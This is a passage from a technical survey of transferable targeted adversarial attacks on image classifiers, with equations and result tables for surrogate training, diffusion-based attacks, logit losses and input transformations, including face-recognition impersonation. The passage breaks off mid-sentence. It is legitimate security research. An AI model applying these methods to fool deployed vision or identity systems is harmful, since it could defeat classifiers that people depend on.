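$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le r} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big],$$

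where $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights and $y$ for the true label. The inner step looks for the most harmful perturbation within a radius $r$, and the outer step adjusts the weights until even that one does little damage. For a small radius,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le r} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \approx \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y) + r\,\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\|_1,$$

so the training penalises large gradients with respect to the pixels. A classifier can no longer afford to depend on a faint pattern that happens to go with a label. The gradients that remain should follow larger structures in the photograph, which other classifiers probably use too.

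*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) applied this idea to targeted attacks. It found that a surrogate trained to resist only small perturbations produces targeted examples that transfer substantially better than those from an ordinary surrogate, even between convolutional networks and transformers. Training against larger perturbations may help less because a strongly robust classifier largely ignores fine texture, which most victims still rely on. An attack computed on such a classifier would miss those features.

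Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested robust surrogates on a larger scale, but only with untargeted attacks. They adversarially trained 36 architectures, then chose four small surrogates and eight larger victims for the transfer experiment, each in an ordinary and a robust version. Their attack adds momentum to integrated gradients, which average the gradient over progressively brighter copies of the photograph. With a budget of 16/255 and 2,000 ImageNet validation photographs, the victims' remaining accuracy was as follows, where a lower figure means a stronger attack:

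| Surrogates | Ordinary victims | Robust victims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Robust surrogates improve the attack by 35 points against robust victims but by only 6 against ordinary ones. Robust classifiers tend to make more mistakes on clean photographs, which may account for part of the 13.2%, but not for the difference between the surrogates, because both rows use the same victims. Awad and colleagues conclude that adversarial training gives networks similar features and therefore a shared weakness. That seems right, but it is mostly a warning to people who defend their models this way. The study offers only modest support for using robust surrogates against ordinary victims, which dominate research on targeted attacks.

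### Matching the surrogate's gradients to the data

The Distribution Relevant Attack, or DRA, works on the surrogate's gradients directly. Wang and colleagues describe it as fine-tuning with the usual classification loss plus a second term, which pulls the classifier's gradient towards a gradient of the data distribution. With a squared distance, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[-\log f_y(x) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x \log f_y(x) - \nabla_x \log p(x\,|\,y)\big\|^2\Big].$$

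Here $p(x\,|\,y)$ is the density of photographs with label $y$, so its gradient points in the direction that makes $x$ a more typical photograph of that class. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts.

Nobody can compute this density, but a standard technique called score matching gets rid of it. Write $g(x)$ for the classifier's gradient $\nabla_x \log f_y(x)$. For photographs of one class, integration by parts gives

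$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x) - \nabla_x \log p(x\,|\,y)\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[\|g(x)\|^2 + 2\,\nabla_x\!\cdot g(x)\big] + \text{constant}.$$

The right-hand side needs only training photographs and the surrogate's own derivatives.

Bayes' rule shows what this adds to an ordinary classifier:

$$\nabla_x \log p(x\,|\,y) = \nabla_x \log p(y\,|\,x) + \nabla_x \log p(x).$$

A classifier normally estimates only $p(y\,|\,x)$, which describes how classes differ. The last term describes what photographs look like in general, and fine-tuning builds it into the surrogate's gradient. In a targeted attack, $y$ is the target label $t$, so each step should move the image towards real photographs of sea lions. That direction depends on the photographs and not on the surrogate's architecture, so it should also move the prediction of a victim trained on similar photographs towards $t$.

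DRA greatly improves untargeted attacks. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the momentum attack with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate fooled the 12 other models and defences on 33% of images on average, compared with 86% for DRA. The rate rose to 75.3% on both a vision transformer (from 14.5%) and a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model (from 13.3%). These figures count every wrong label, including mistakes the victim makes without any attack. The benchmark has no targeted results for DRA.

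BPA, an attack in the same benchmark, gets better gradients from a surrogate without changing its weights. It changes only how gradients pass backwards through the non-linear layers, and it averaged 64% on the same 12 victims. Four methods that train or fine-tune the surrogate (MTA, DSM, AGS and Model Alignment) averaged between 45% and 64%. DRA is therefore an exception among retrained surrogates, and its success is stronger evidence for its particular objective than for retraining in general.

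### Flattening the loss and imitating an ensemble

SASD-WS (sharpness-aware self-distillation with weight scaling, CVPR 2024) retrains the surrogate on about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. It includes results for targeted attacks.

In self-distillation, a network learns to reproduce the probabilities of a teacher with the same architecture. The sharpness-aware version measures the error at the worst set of weights near the current ones. In outline, the objective is

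$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\rho\| \le r} \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,f_{\theta+\rho}(x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\rho$ is a small change to the weights. Training favours weights whose neighbours all give nearly the same output, which Wang and colleagues call a flatter loss landscape. A perturbation computed on such a surrogate should depend less on the exact values of its weights.

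In this argument, the victim is a slightly altered surrogate. This describes a second ResNet-50 trained from a different initialization fairly well, but it is only a loose analogy for a vision transformer, because a transformer's weights don't correspond to those of a convolutional network.

Weight scaling imitates an attack on many networks at once. Suppose the attacker made many copies of the surrogate, kept each weight with probability $q$, deleted the rest and averaged the outputs. For a single linear layer $W$ and a random mask $M$ of ones and zeros,

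$$\mathbb{E}_M\big[(M \odot W)\,x\big] = q\,W x.$$

Multiplying the weights by $q$ gives the same average with one network. The equality is only approximate across several non-linear layers, but the multiplication takes almost no computation. Attacking several networks together raised targeted transfer in the 2016 experiments, so imitating that effect might help too.

Wang and colleagues report that SASD-WS achieved targeted success of 82.2% on VGG-16, 78.9% on MobileNet-v2 and 66.8% on Inception-v3. Its success on four transformers ranged from 18.3% to 64.5%. Four of the five defences reduced success to less than 1%. The plain ensemble in the same comparison, which apparently attacks three unmodified convolutional networks together, reached 40.4% on VGG-16 and less than 1% on every transformer.

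Another method, MBA, fine-tunes the surrogate once and draws several networks from an approximate distribution over its weights. It averaged 40.5%, close to the 42.2% of SASD-WS (both averages include ResNet-50), and did better than SASD-WS on VGG-16 and two of the transformers. Both ways of fine-tuning produced targeted examples that transfer to transformers, which the unmodified ensemble almost never did. This is decent evidence for fine-tuning the surrogate, but weaker evidence for flatness or weight scaling in particular.

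### How a pretrained generator steers the attack

A diffusion model is trained to predict the noise in photographs that have had various amounts of random noise added. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Up to a scaling factor, the predicted noise estimates $-\nabla_x \log p(x)$ for images at the input's noise level. A downloaded diffusion model thus supplies the same kind of information that DRA builds into a classifier by fine-tuning.

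Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, combine the two gradients during generation. The diffusion model first takes an ordinary denoising step towards an image of the true class, which gives $\bar{x}_{n-1}$ at step $n$. The attack then adds a push from the surrogate towards the target label:

$$\tilde{x}_{n-1} = \bar{x}_{n-1} + s\,\sigma_n^2\,\nabla \log f_t(\bar{x}_{n-1}).$$

The scale $s$ is 0.3, and $\sigma_n$ is the noise level at that step. After 1,000 steps the attack uses another surrogate gradient to improve the starting noise, and it runs three such rounds. It uses a pretrained diffusion model from OpenAI and requires no training. If the result must resemble a given photograph, the attack finds the regions that matter most for the true label and, at every step, blends in those regions from a noisy copy of the photograph.

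Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, start from the photograph and need only part of an image generator. Stable Diffusion includes an autoencoder, whose encoder compresses an image into a small grid of numbers, called a latent, and whose decoder turns the grid back into pixels. Their attack, LTA, keeps both parts fixed and changes the latent $z$. With $D$ for the decoder, it minimises

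$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(T(D(z))),\, y)\big] + \lambda\,\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\max\big(0,\; |D(z)_i - x_i| - \epsilon\big),$$

where $d$ is the number of colour values. The first part makes the surrogate doubt the true label under random resizing and cropping. The second charges a price for each value that changes by more than $\epsilon$. Every tenth step, the attack also blurs the change to the latent. A small change to a latent usually decodes into smooth, broad variations in the image, and Shaar and colleagues believe that classifiers of different designs respond to these more alike than to fine noise.

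*IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole of Stable Diffusion. It encodes the photograph, takes the latent through 20 of 50 noising steps and splits it with a wavelet transform into a coarse part and a detailed part. It perturbs only the coarse part, then denoises and decodes the result. Computing the gradient through the denoising steps usually requires storing every intermediate state. IDATA instead runs two linked copies of the latent, which let it undo each step exactly and recompute the states when needed. This cuts peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes.

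LTA and IDATA are both untargeted. An attacker could replace the first part of either loss with cross-entropy towards a target label, but the published success rates would be a poor predictor of the targeted rates, because the two differ widely for attacks such as BSR. LTA's untargeted success rate from a ResNet-50 surrogate averaged 89.9% over nine classifiers (including the surrogate), compared with 83.4% for P2FA, the best pixel-based attack in the comparison. IDATA averaged 62.7% from ResNet-50 over ten other classifiers, which misclassify about 11% of the photographs without any attack.

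The ablations in both papers don't support their claim that smooth, low-frequency changes account for some of the transfer. Restricting IDATA's perturbation to the coarse part of the latent lowered average success from 67.3% to 65.0%, and adding the blur to a basic version of LTA lowered it from 96.8% to 82.0%. Image quality improved by standard measures in both cases. The restrictions may also have made the changes smaller, so these results can't separate the effect of frequency from that of size.

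The figures reported for ScoreAdv on ImageNet are probably not targeted success rates, although Huang and Tang call it a targeted attack and it pushes the surrogate towards a chosen label. They report average success of 49.8% to 57.3% on unseen classifiers, depending on the surrogate, but do not define success. Their baselines suggest that they count any wrong label as a success. A plain iterative attack from ResNet-50 averages 23.8% in their comparison, whereas the 2016 study measured at most 4% for targeted transfer from a single network. Another diffusion-based attack, DiffAttack, reaches 42.1% on Inception-v3, close to the 47% that two other groups measured in untargeted tests.

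The best targeted evidence for a borrowed image model is still the ablation of 2D-TGAF, which trains a perturbation generator as well.

### Success rates without a pixel budget

ScoreAdv and IDATA don't limit how much a pixel may change, so they solve a different problem from attacks that do, and a higher success rate may only reflect the extra freedom. Supporters of such unrestricted attacks reasonably argue that the largest change to any pixel is a poor measure of what people notice. A slight shift in lighting can change every pixel a lot and look natural, while faint noise on a clear sky can stand out.

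LTA shows how easily the difference can escape notice, because its budget is nominally 16/255. Image-quality tables often include the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when two images are closer. If $e$ is the root-mean-square change on a scale from 0 to 1, then

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = -20 \log_{10} e.$$

If no value changes by more than 16/255, $e$ is at most 16/255 and the PSNR is at least 24.05 decibels. LTA averages 22.26 decibels with a ResNet-50 surrogate, so at least some of its images break the 16/255 limit. Passing a photograph through the autoencoder without an attack gives 25.98 decibels, equivalent to a typical change of about 13 on the 0–255 scale.

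The penalty in LTA's loss is too weak to prevent this. With the published weight of $\lambda = 10$, an average excess of 10/255 per value would give a penalty of about 0.4, while the cross-entropy for a confidently wrong answer can be many times larger. Shaar and colleagues varied the budget from 4/255 to 32/255 and found that average success stayed between 89.5% and 89.9%. They present this as stability, but it suggests that the penalty hardly constrains the attack, because a binding limit would have made success vary with the budget.

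The same problem affects their most striking result, in which LTA reached 98.4% from a VGG-16 surrogate, about 19 points more than the best competing attack. Shaar and colleagues suggest that VGG-16 has simple features that many networks share. But larger perturbations may explain much of the success, because the PSNR in that experiment was only 18.75, which means pixels typically changed by roughly 29 on the 0–255 scale.

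They also ran a small test of what people notice. Eight participants saw clean and altered images one at a time and judged whether each was original. For a ResNet-50 surrogate, the results can be set beside the size of the changes:

| Attack | Average untargeted success | Approximate root-mean-square change (0–255) | Judged original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GI-FGSM (pixel-based) | 52.2% | 13 | 19.2% |
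| P2FA (pixel-based) | 83.4% | 11 | 11.5% |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 51.1% | 17 | 57.0% |
| LTA (latent) | 89.9% | 20 | 19.0% |

Participants judged 91.5% of the clean images to be original. DiffAttack makes larger changes than either pixel-based attack but is much harder to spot, which supports the case against pixel budgets. LTA is about as easy to spot as GI-FGSM but succeeds far more often. This suggests that LTA's advantage does not come simply from making more visible changes, although eight participants are too few to confirm this.

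Pan and colleagues place bounded and unbounded attacks in one table and compare their visibility with LPIPS, which uses a pretrained network to estimate how different two images look. IDATA scores 0.133 from ResNet-50, and a pixel-based attack called DI-FGSM scores 0.143, so by that measure they alter images about equally. But IDATA, unlike DI-FGSM, includes LPIPS in its loss, and an attack that optimises a measure will tend to score well on it, even if people can see the changes. Wang and colleagues warn against comparing attacks from different categories, but they also list DiffAttack, at 48.2%, beside trained generators that score up to 75.1%.

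For targeted attacks, the pixel budget also stops the attacker from simply drawing the target, which an image generator could easily do. Without a budget, somebody has to check that people still see the original object. ScoreAdv's results on face recognition show why. The attack steers an image towards a photograph of another person. With a surrogate called IR152, it succeeds on the unseen FaceNet for 83.9% of images from one collection, while the other attacks reach at most 26.3%. Success seems to mean impersonation, although Huang and Tang don't define it here either. The altered face may fool FaceNet while people still see the original person, or it may simply have come to resemble the target. Measures of image quality can't be used to distinguish these two cases.

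To make many of these attacks comparable, the attacker could clip every pixel of the decoded image to within 16/255 of the original, as TTP does with its generator's output, and measure success again. Shaar and colleagues reject clipping during optimisation because re-encoding the clipped image would disturb the latent, but clipping the finished image once requires no re-encoding. Success would probably fall, and the size of the fall would show how much the attack depends on exceeding the budget.

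### Whether a downloaded generator counts as data

An attacker using LTA collects no images and trains no network. They download Stable Diffusion's autoencoder just as they download the surrogate, and anyone else can do the same. On this view, the generator is a public tool, and the survey by Suya and colleagues would probably treat it like a pretrained surrogate.

The opposing view is that an attack that borrows an image generator also uses the images the generator was trained on. Stable Diffusion learned from an enormous collection of pictures, and the OpenAI model in ScoreAdv learned from ImageNet. When the victims are ImageNet classifiers, that model brings their training data into the attack in condensed form. DRA fine-tunes a classifier on photographs to estimate $\nabla_x \log p(x)$, and a downloaded denoiser also provides an estimate of this gradient. If the fine-tuning counts as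 using data, the download should count too, even though someone else did the training.

But the same reasoning applies to the surrogate. Awad and colleagues are releasing their adversarially trained models. An attacker who downloads one meets the definition of a data-free attack, even though an attacker who trained the same model would be using extra data and would compute identical perturbations. The definition describes what the attacker had to do more than where the information came from.

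Treating an image generator as a public tool is more useful for judging a threat, since a real attacker will use whatever is available. This view holds best for everyday photographs. Some kinds of medical scan may have no suitable public generator, in which case the attacker would have to collect images and train one. But if the question is whether one surrogate and one photograph are enough, the generator has to count as an addition, because an attack that fails without Stable Diffusion needs more than those two things, however easy Stable Diffusion is to download.

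## The case that a surrogate and one image are enough

The main argument for using extra data is that iterative attacks did badly without it. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, argue that those attacks did badly because researchers stopped them too early. Untargeted attacks converge within a few steps, and researchers had copied the habit of running 20 steps or fewer when they studied targeted attacks. With 300 steps and a different loss, an ordinary iterative attack on one surrogate made an unseen network assign the chosen label to more than 70% of images. The attack needed no training and no images beyond the one it perturbed.

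### More steps and a different loss

Zhao and colleagues tested attacks on four networks of different designs, using the 1,000 ImageNet-Compatible photographs and their assigned targets. Each network served in turn as the surrogate, with the other three as victims. Every attack combined momentum, gradient blurring and random resizing, with a budget of 16/255 and steps of 2/255, so only the loss varied. Running 300 steps took about three seconds per image.

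One loss was cross-entropy. Another, Po+Trip, measures distance to the target in a way that keeps the gradient large, and also pushes the image away from its true label. The third was the logit loss, $-z_t$, where the logit $z_t$ is the surrogate's raw score for the target. Targeted success rates after 20, 100 and 300 steps, in per cent, include:

| Surrogate → victim | Cross-entropy | Logit loss |
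|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 26.9 / 39.4 / 42.6 | 29.3 / 63.3 / 72.5 |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 17.3 / 27.3 / 30.4 | 24.0 / 55.7 / 62.7 |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 13.1 / 17.3 / 19.4 | 17.2 / 39.7 / 43.7 |
| VGG-16 → ResNet-50 | 0.7 / 0.4 / 0.6 | 3.3 / 8.7 / 11.2 |
| Inception-v3 → ResNet-50 | 0.6 / 2.1 / 2.4 | 0.8 / 1.6 / 2.9 |

The two changes depend on each other. At 20 steps, the logit loss is barely ahead of cross-entropy on the first pair, so someone testing it with the small number of steps that used to be standard could easily have dismissed it. Cross-entropy makes most of its gains by step 100, while the logit loss is still improving at step 300.

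Stopping early can also rank attacks incorrectly. In a test using several surrogates with designs similar to the victim's, Po+Trip led cross-entropy 56.8% to 51.6% after 20 steps but trailed it 84.4% to 87.7% after 100.

The last two rows of the table seriously limit the claim that one surrogate is enough, because it has to be the right surrogate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 work well because of their skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it and give gradients a more direct route back to the pixels. Inception-v3 is also a difficult victim, and even the logit loss reached only 9.4% on it with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

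The success rate also depends on the target label. When Zhao and colleagues chose the label that ranked second for the clean photograph, cross-entropy succeeded on 89.9% of images and the logit loss on 83.8%. For the label that ranked last, the rates were 25.1% and 52.8%. The results for the last-ranked label are more relevant because an attacker who wants a particular label usually can't choose one that the model already ranks highly.

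### What the vanishing gradient explains

The usual explanation for the logit loss is that it avoids cross-entropy's shrinking gradient. With $p_k$ for the surrogate's probability of label $k$, cross-entropy is

$$\mathcal{L}_{CE} = -\log p_t = -z_t + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

Differentiating with respect to the scores gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{CE}}{\partial z_t} = p_t - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{CE}}{\partial z_k} = p_k \quad (k \ne t).$$

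The logit loss has a derivative of $-1$ in the target's score and zero in every other label's score. If the surrogate already gives the target a probability of 0.999, the derivative of cross-entropy in the target's score is $-0.001$, a thousand times smaller in magnitude than that of the logit loss.

But the iterative attack removes this difference, because it divides each gradient by its size and then uses only the sign of the running sum. If the whole gradient becomes a thousand times smaller, every pixel still moves by the same 2/255 in the same direction. Rounding is unlikely to be the problem either. With cross-entropy, the target's score tends to settle about 10 above its rivals' scores. This leaves each rival with a probability of about 0.00005, which is well within the range of ordinary computer arithmetic.

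The scale of the gradients would matter in a program that doesn't normalise them. The published pseudocode for Everywhere Attack, a method described below, adds each blurred gradient to the sum without normalising it. With cross-entropy, one early gradient of size 1 would then count as much as a thousand later ones of size 0.001, and the later steps would hardly change the direction of the updates. Zhao and colleagues' formula does normalise the gradients, so if their program follows it, the advantage must have another cause.

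The two losses also push in different directions. Let $\phi$ be the list of features that enters the surrogate's last layer and $w_k$ the weights for label $k$, so that $z_k = w_k \cdot \phi + b_k$. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, derive the gradient with respect to $\phi$, which one can rearrange as

$$\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}_{CE} = -(1-p_t)\Big[w_t - \sum_{k\neq t}\frac{p_k}{1-p_t}\,w_k\Big], \qquad \nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}_{logit} = -w_t.$$

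Normalising removes the factor $1-p_t$, which is the part that vanishes, and leaves the bracket. The bracket points towards the target and away from a weighted average of the other labels, in which the strongest rivals count most. If the target has probability 0.999 and one rival has 0.0009, the direction is $w_t$ minus 0.9 times that rival's weights, and all the other labels share the last 0.1 of the average. Much of the effect of cross-entropy is therefore to separate the target from its closest rival on the surrogate, and another network may well have a different closest rival.

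Cross-entropy also depends only on differences between scores, so it doesn't keep the target's own score high. Weng and colleagues tracked 50 images on a ResNet-50. Under cross-entropy, the scores of the target and the closest competing classes rose quickly, peaked and then fell together, while the margin between them stayed the same. The attack evidently kept changing the image but no longer made it look more like the target. Under the logit loss, the target's score kept rising.

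### Logit calibration

Weng and colleagues conclude that an attack should keep widening the margin between the target and the other labels. Their simplest method divides all scores by a constant $\tau$, the temperature, before computing cross-entropy. With only two labels, a probability of 0.999 corresponds to a margin of 6.9. At $\tau = 5$, the surrogate doesn't reach that probability until the margin between the original scores is 34.5.

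Temperature offers a good test of the two explanations. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}_\tau = -\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_k \hat{p}_k\,(w_t - w_k),$$

where $\hat{p}_k$ are the probabilities after the division. Normalising removes $1/\tau$ and any other change of scale, which leaves temperature one way to act: it spreads the weight over more rivals. At very high temperatures all labels count equally, the average of their weights is close to zero, and the direction becomes $w_t$, the same as for the logit loss. Success from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 after 300 steps follows this prediction closely:

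| Loss | Targeted success |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, $\tau=0.5$ | 19.5% |
| Cross-entropy, $\tau=1$ (ordinary) | 42.7% |
| Cross-entropy, $\tau=2$ | 67.7% |
| Cross-entropy, $\tau=5$ | 77.8% |
| Cross-entropy, $\tau=20$ | 74.3% |
| Cross-entropy, $\tau=100$ | 72.3% |
| Logit loss | 71.8% |

The best result lies between the extremes, which suggests that suppressing a broad set of rival labels works better than ignoring them or concentrating on one or two. Zhao and colleagues found that the C&W loss, which compares the target with its single strongest rival, was consistently worse than the logit loss, and they proposed that suppressing other labels hinders the attack. The result at $\tau=5$ is evidence against that as a general rule, though it is compatible with their measurements.

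The best temperature varies with the surrogate. From VGG-16 to ResNet-50, $\tau=5$ reached only 6.9%, compared with 11.6% for the logit loss. Weng and colleagues therefore also tried dividing the scores by the gap between the two highest, which changes at every step. Once the target leads, its lead after division is always 1, so its probability cannot exceed $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. This version needs no tuning. From VGG-16 it reached 12.0%, slightly better than the logit loss, and from ResNet-50 it reached 76.5%, nearly matching $\tau=5$.

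In one experiment, margin calibration scored 61.3%, 51.6% and 43.1% on target labels ranked 200th, 500th and 800th, which seems to show it failing on unlikely targets. But it scored 76.5% on randomly assigned targets with the same two networks, and this is hard to reconcile with the lower figures because a random target has an average rank of about 500. Ordinary cross-entropy also scored much lower in that experiment than it did for Zhao and colleagues, so some setting probably differed.

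A third version uses the angle between $\phi$ and $w_t$ as the loss, so the attack gains nothing by making the features larger. It reached 77.2% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 but only 0.5% from VGG-16 to ResNet-50, and Weng and colleagues don't know why. A follow-up, *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024), acknowledges that having to pick a calibration for each new surrogate is a practical weakness, and proposes a normalised version that also outperforms the logit loss.

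Calibration also helps attackers who have extra data. Weng and colleagues trained TTP's generators on the same number of ImageNet photographs, but replaced the matching losses with cross-entropy at $\tau=5$, which requires no photographs of the target class. Average success on four unseen networks was 90.2%, compared with 79.7% for TTP's own losses and 76.0% for ordinary cross-entropy. Comparing a generator from 2021 with a newer iterative attack is therefore partly a comparison of losses, and a poor result for the generator would be weaker evidence about the value of its training images than it appears.

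### Random resizing and rendered objects

These attacks need more than the loss to transfer. When Zhao and colleagues tested momentum, blurring and random resizing separately, only resizing produced substantial targeted transfer. Momentum can't correct a direction that works only on the surrogate, and blurring uses the same fixed kernel at every step.

The resizing method, DI (diverse inputs), comes from *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018). With a set probability at each step, it changes the image to a random size and surrounds it with a random amount of black padding before computing the gradient. Over many steps, the attack approximately minimises

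$$\mathbb{E}_T\big[\mathcal{L}(f(T(x')),\,t)\big],$$

the average loss over all random transformations $T$. A pattern that works only at exact pixel positions loses its effect under most of them. The 2018 experiments also tried rotation and flipping, and found that resizing with padding transferred best. *S4ST* later built a whole attack around scaling.

Byun, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples through Object-Based Diverse Input*, use much stronger transformations. People can still recognise a picture printed on a pillow, and an image that resembles the target to a classifier should likewise still be classified as the target when it is printed on an object. At each step, their method, ODI, picks a 3D model of a package, pillow or book and paints the current image onto its surface. It then renders the object from a random angle and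 distance, with random lighting and a random background. The renderer is differentiable, so the gradient passes back through it to the flat image. The finished adversarial example is an ordinary flat picture. ODI needs a few 3D models, but no photographs and no training.

Byun and colleagues tested four surrogates against nine victims each, with the logit loss and 300 steps. Averaging their results over all 36 pairs gives:

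| Input transformation | Average targeted success | Seconds per image, ResNet-50 surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| DI | 12.6% | 2.7 |
| RDI | 20.3% | 2.3 |
| RDI with variance tuning | 26.3% | 14.1 |
| ODI | 37.6% | 6.0 |
| ODI with variance tuning | 47.0% | 57.2 |

RDI is almost the same as DI, but it applies the transformation at every step and shrinks the padded image back to its original size. For transfer from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3, this alone raised the success rate from 10.5% to 32.4% without extra computation. Many later papers still use DI in their baseline, which makes the baseline weaker than necessary.

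Variance tuning is slow because it corrects each gradient using gradients from nearby images. The paper's headline improvement, from 28.3% to 47.0%, compares ODI plus variance tuning with the best baseline for each surrogate. ODI alone accounts for about half of that rise and takes a tenth of the time. Neither version works well against the two adversarially trained victims, where the highest success rate was 8.7%.

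The success rate depends on which objects the image is painted on. In attacks from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, it was 38.1% with only a T-shirt, 68.6% with only a pillow, 71.6% with the three chosen objects, and 66.3% with all six. Byun and colleagues made these comparisons on the same victim models as their main results, and an attacker in the strict black-box setting could not choose objects by testing them on the victim.

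### Regions of one photograph instead of many photographs

In *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022) agree with supporters of generators that more universal perturbations transfer better, but they try to get this benefit from a single image.

They first measured the link between a perturbation's universality, meaning how well it works on other images, and its transfer to other networks. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, they computed a perturbation for each photograph, added it to all the other photographs and counted how often the network gave the target label. Perturbations made with random resizing, blurring and momentum worked on more of the other photographs than those from the basic attack, and such perturbations also transfer better to other networks. This correlation across two kinds of attack doesn't show that universality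 causes transfer.

Their method, self-universality (SU), crops a random region covering a tenth of the photograph's area and enlarges it to full size. The same perturbation $\delta$ then has to work on the full photograph $x$ and the enlarged region $\hat{x}$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),t) + \mathcal{L}(f(\hat{x}+\delta),t) - \lambda\cos\big(h(x+\delta),\,h(\hat{x}+\delta)\big).$$

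Here $h$ gives the surrogate's features at an intermediate layer. The cosine term rewards perturbations that produce similar features on both images, which is easiest when the perturbation's features dominate the photograph's.

When attacks built on DenseNet-121 were tested on ResNet-50, SU raised their success rate from 18.4% to 39.4% with cross-entropy and from 43.7% to 50.2% with the logit loss. Most of the improvement comes from the cosine term. Over all pairs of networks, adding the cropped regions raised the average success rate with cross-entropy from 9.8% to 10.9%, and adding the cosine term raised it to 15.6%. Taking the crops from the centre or the corners made little difference, which fits the claim that the perturbation no longer depends on the object in the photograph. SU needs many steps, and after 20 it did worse than the attack it builds on.

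Zhao and colleagues made their patterns without a photograph. Starting from a uniformly grey image, they ran the logit attack for 300 steps and added the resulting pattern to 1,000 photographs. When tested on the same network they were made on, the patterns produced the chosen label for 65.9% of photographs on VGG-16, 22.8% on ResNet-50 and 4.7% on Inception-v3, averaged over all 1,000 target labels. So a surrogate's weights can supply universal patterns without any photographs, although these rates don't measure transfer to an unseen network.

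*Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) also divides up the photograph, but for a different reason. Networks rely on different parts of an image when deciding whether it shows, say, a marmoset, so an attack may build marmoset features in a part that the surrogate relies on but the victim doesn't. Everywhere Attack splits the image into a 4×4 grid and picks nine blocks at random at each step. For each block, it makes an extra image that keeps only that block and fills the rest with the dataset's average colour. It then attacks these nine images and the full image together, all with the same target. Ideally, every block ends up able to produce the target label by itself.

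Zeng and colleagues tested the explanation by measuring how much of the victim's attention area the surrogate's attention area covers. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim, the share rose from 38% to 65%. Some of that increase is automatic, because spreading the surrogate's attention over a larger area covers more of any victim's.

The success rates are better evidence. With the logit loss and 200 steps, Everywhere Attack raised the average success rate over four victims from 38.6% to 49.7% with a ResNet-50 surrogate, and from 2.1% to 8.4% with Inception-v3. The gain was especially large on Swin, a vision transformer, where the success rate with ResNet-50 rose from 13.4% to 28.8%. However, each step of Everywhere Attack processes ten images instead of one, so the two attacks did not use equal computation. Running the ordinary attack for more steps would probably have closed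 some of the gap, though perhaps not much on transformers.

The method also helps on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, where the average rose from 46.0% to 55.9%. Those runs also used random resizing. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) found that, for untargeted attacks, resizing can reduce transfer from robust surrogates, so the usual use of resizing may not be best for them.

### Fine-tuning the finished example

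An attacker can also take a finished adversarial example and improve it with a few more steps that use the surrogate's intermediate features. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2024) propose one such method, averaging along fine-tuning (AaF), which starts after 160 steps of an ordinary attack.

AaF first works out which features matter for the target. It hides random patches of the adversarial example, computes how the target's score depends on each feature at a chosen layer, then averages over many such masks and smooths the result. Call this $\Delta_t$. The same procedure on the clean photograph gives $\Delta_y$, the importance of each feature for the true label. The next ten steps increase

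$$\sum_j \big(\Delta_t - \beta\,\Delta_y\big)_j\, h(x')_j, \qquad \beta = 0.2,$$

within the usual budget, which strengthens features that support the target and weakens those that support the true label. Random masking matters because a feature that counts only when the whole image is intact is likely to be a peculiarity of the surrogate.

An earlier method, FFT, already did almost all of this and kept the last image. Zeng and colleagues noticed that the images from successive steps circle around the edge of a region where the target's score is high. They therefore average them:

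$$x_{\text{avg}} = \frac{\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^{\,n-1-i}\,x_i}{\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^{\,n-1-i}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.8.$$

The average counts later images more, and it can't exceed the perturbation budget because every image in it is within the budget. The idea comes from training networks, where averaging the weights from several late points often gives a model that does better on new data.

The logit attack from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 reached a success rate of 61.9% without fine-tuning, 64.1% with FFT and 69.3% with AaF. The cross-entropy attack from DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 reached 11.3%, 34.8% and 50.3%, respectively. AaF also masks and smooths the features differently from FFT, so averaging may not explain all of its gain over FFT. The attack without fine-tuning ran for 200 steps, so a longer run doesn't explain AaF's lead. Zeng and colleagues report that AaF comes close to trained generators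 on some victim models.

### Borrowing features from other images

Clean feature mixup (CFM) is a harder case for the definition of a data-free attack. *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (Byun, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) addresses the concern that an attack may exploit only a few features that sway the surrogate, and so fail on a victim model that doesn't rely on them. CFM adds interference that forces the attack to use a wider range of features.

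The attacker perturbs a batch of photographs together. Before starting, they run the clean photographs through the surrogate once and store the features at its deeper layers. During the attack, each of these layers randomly mixes stored features into the current ones:

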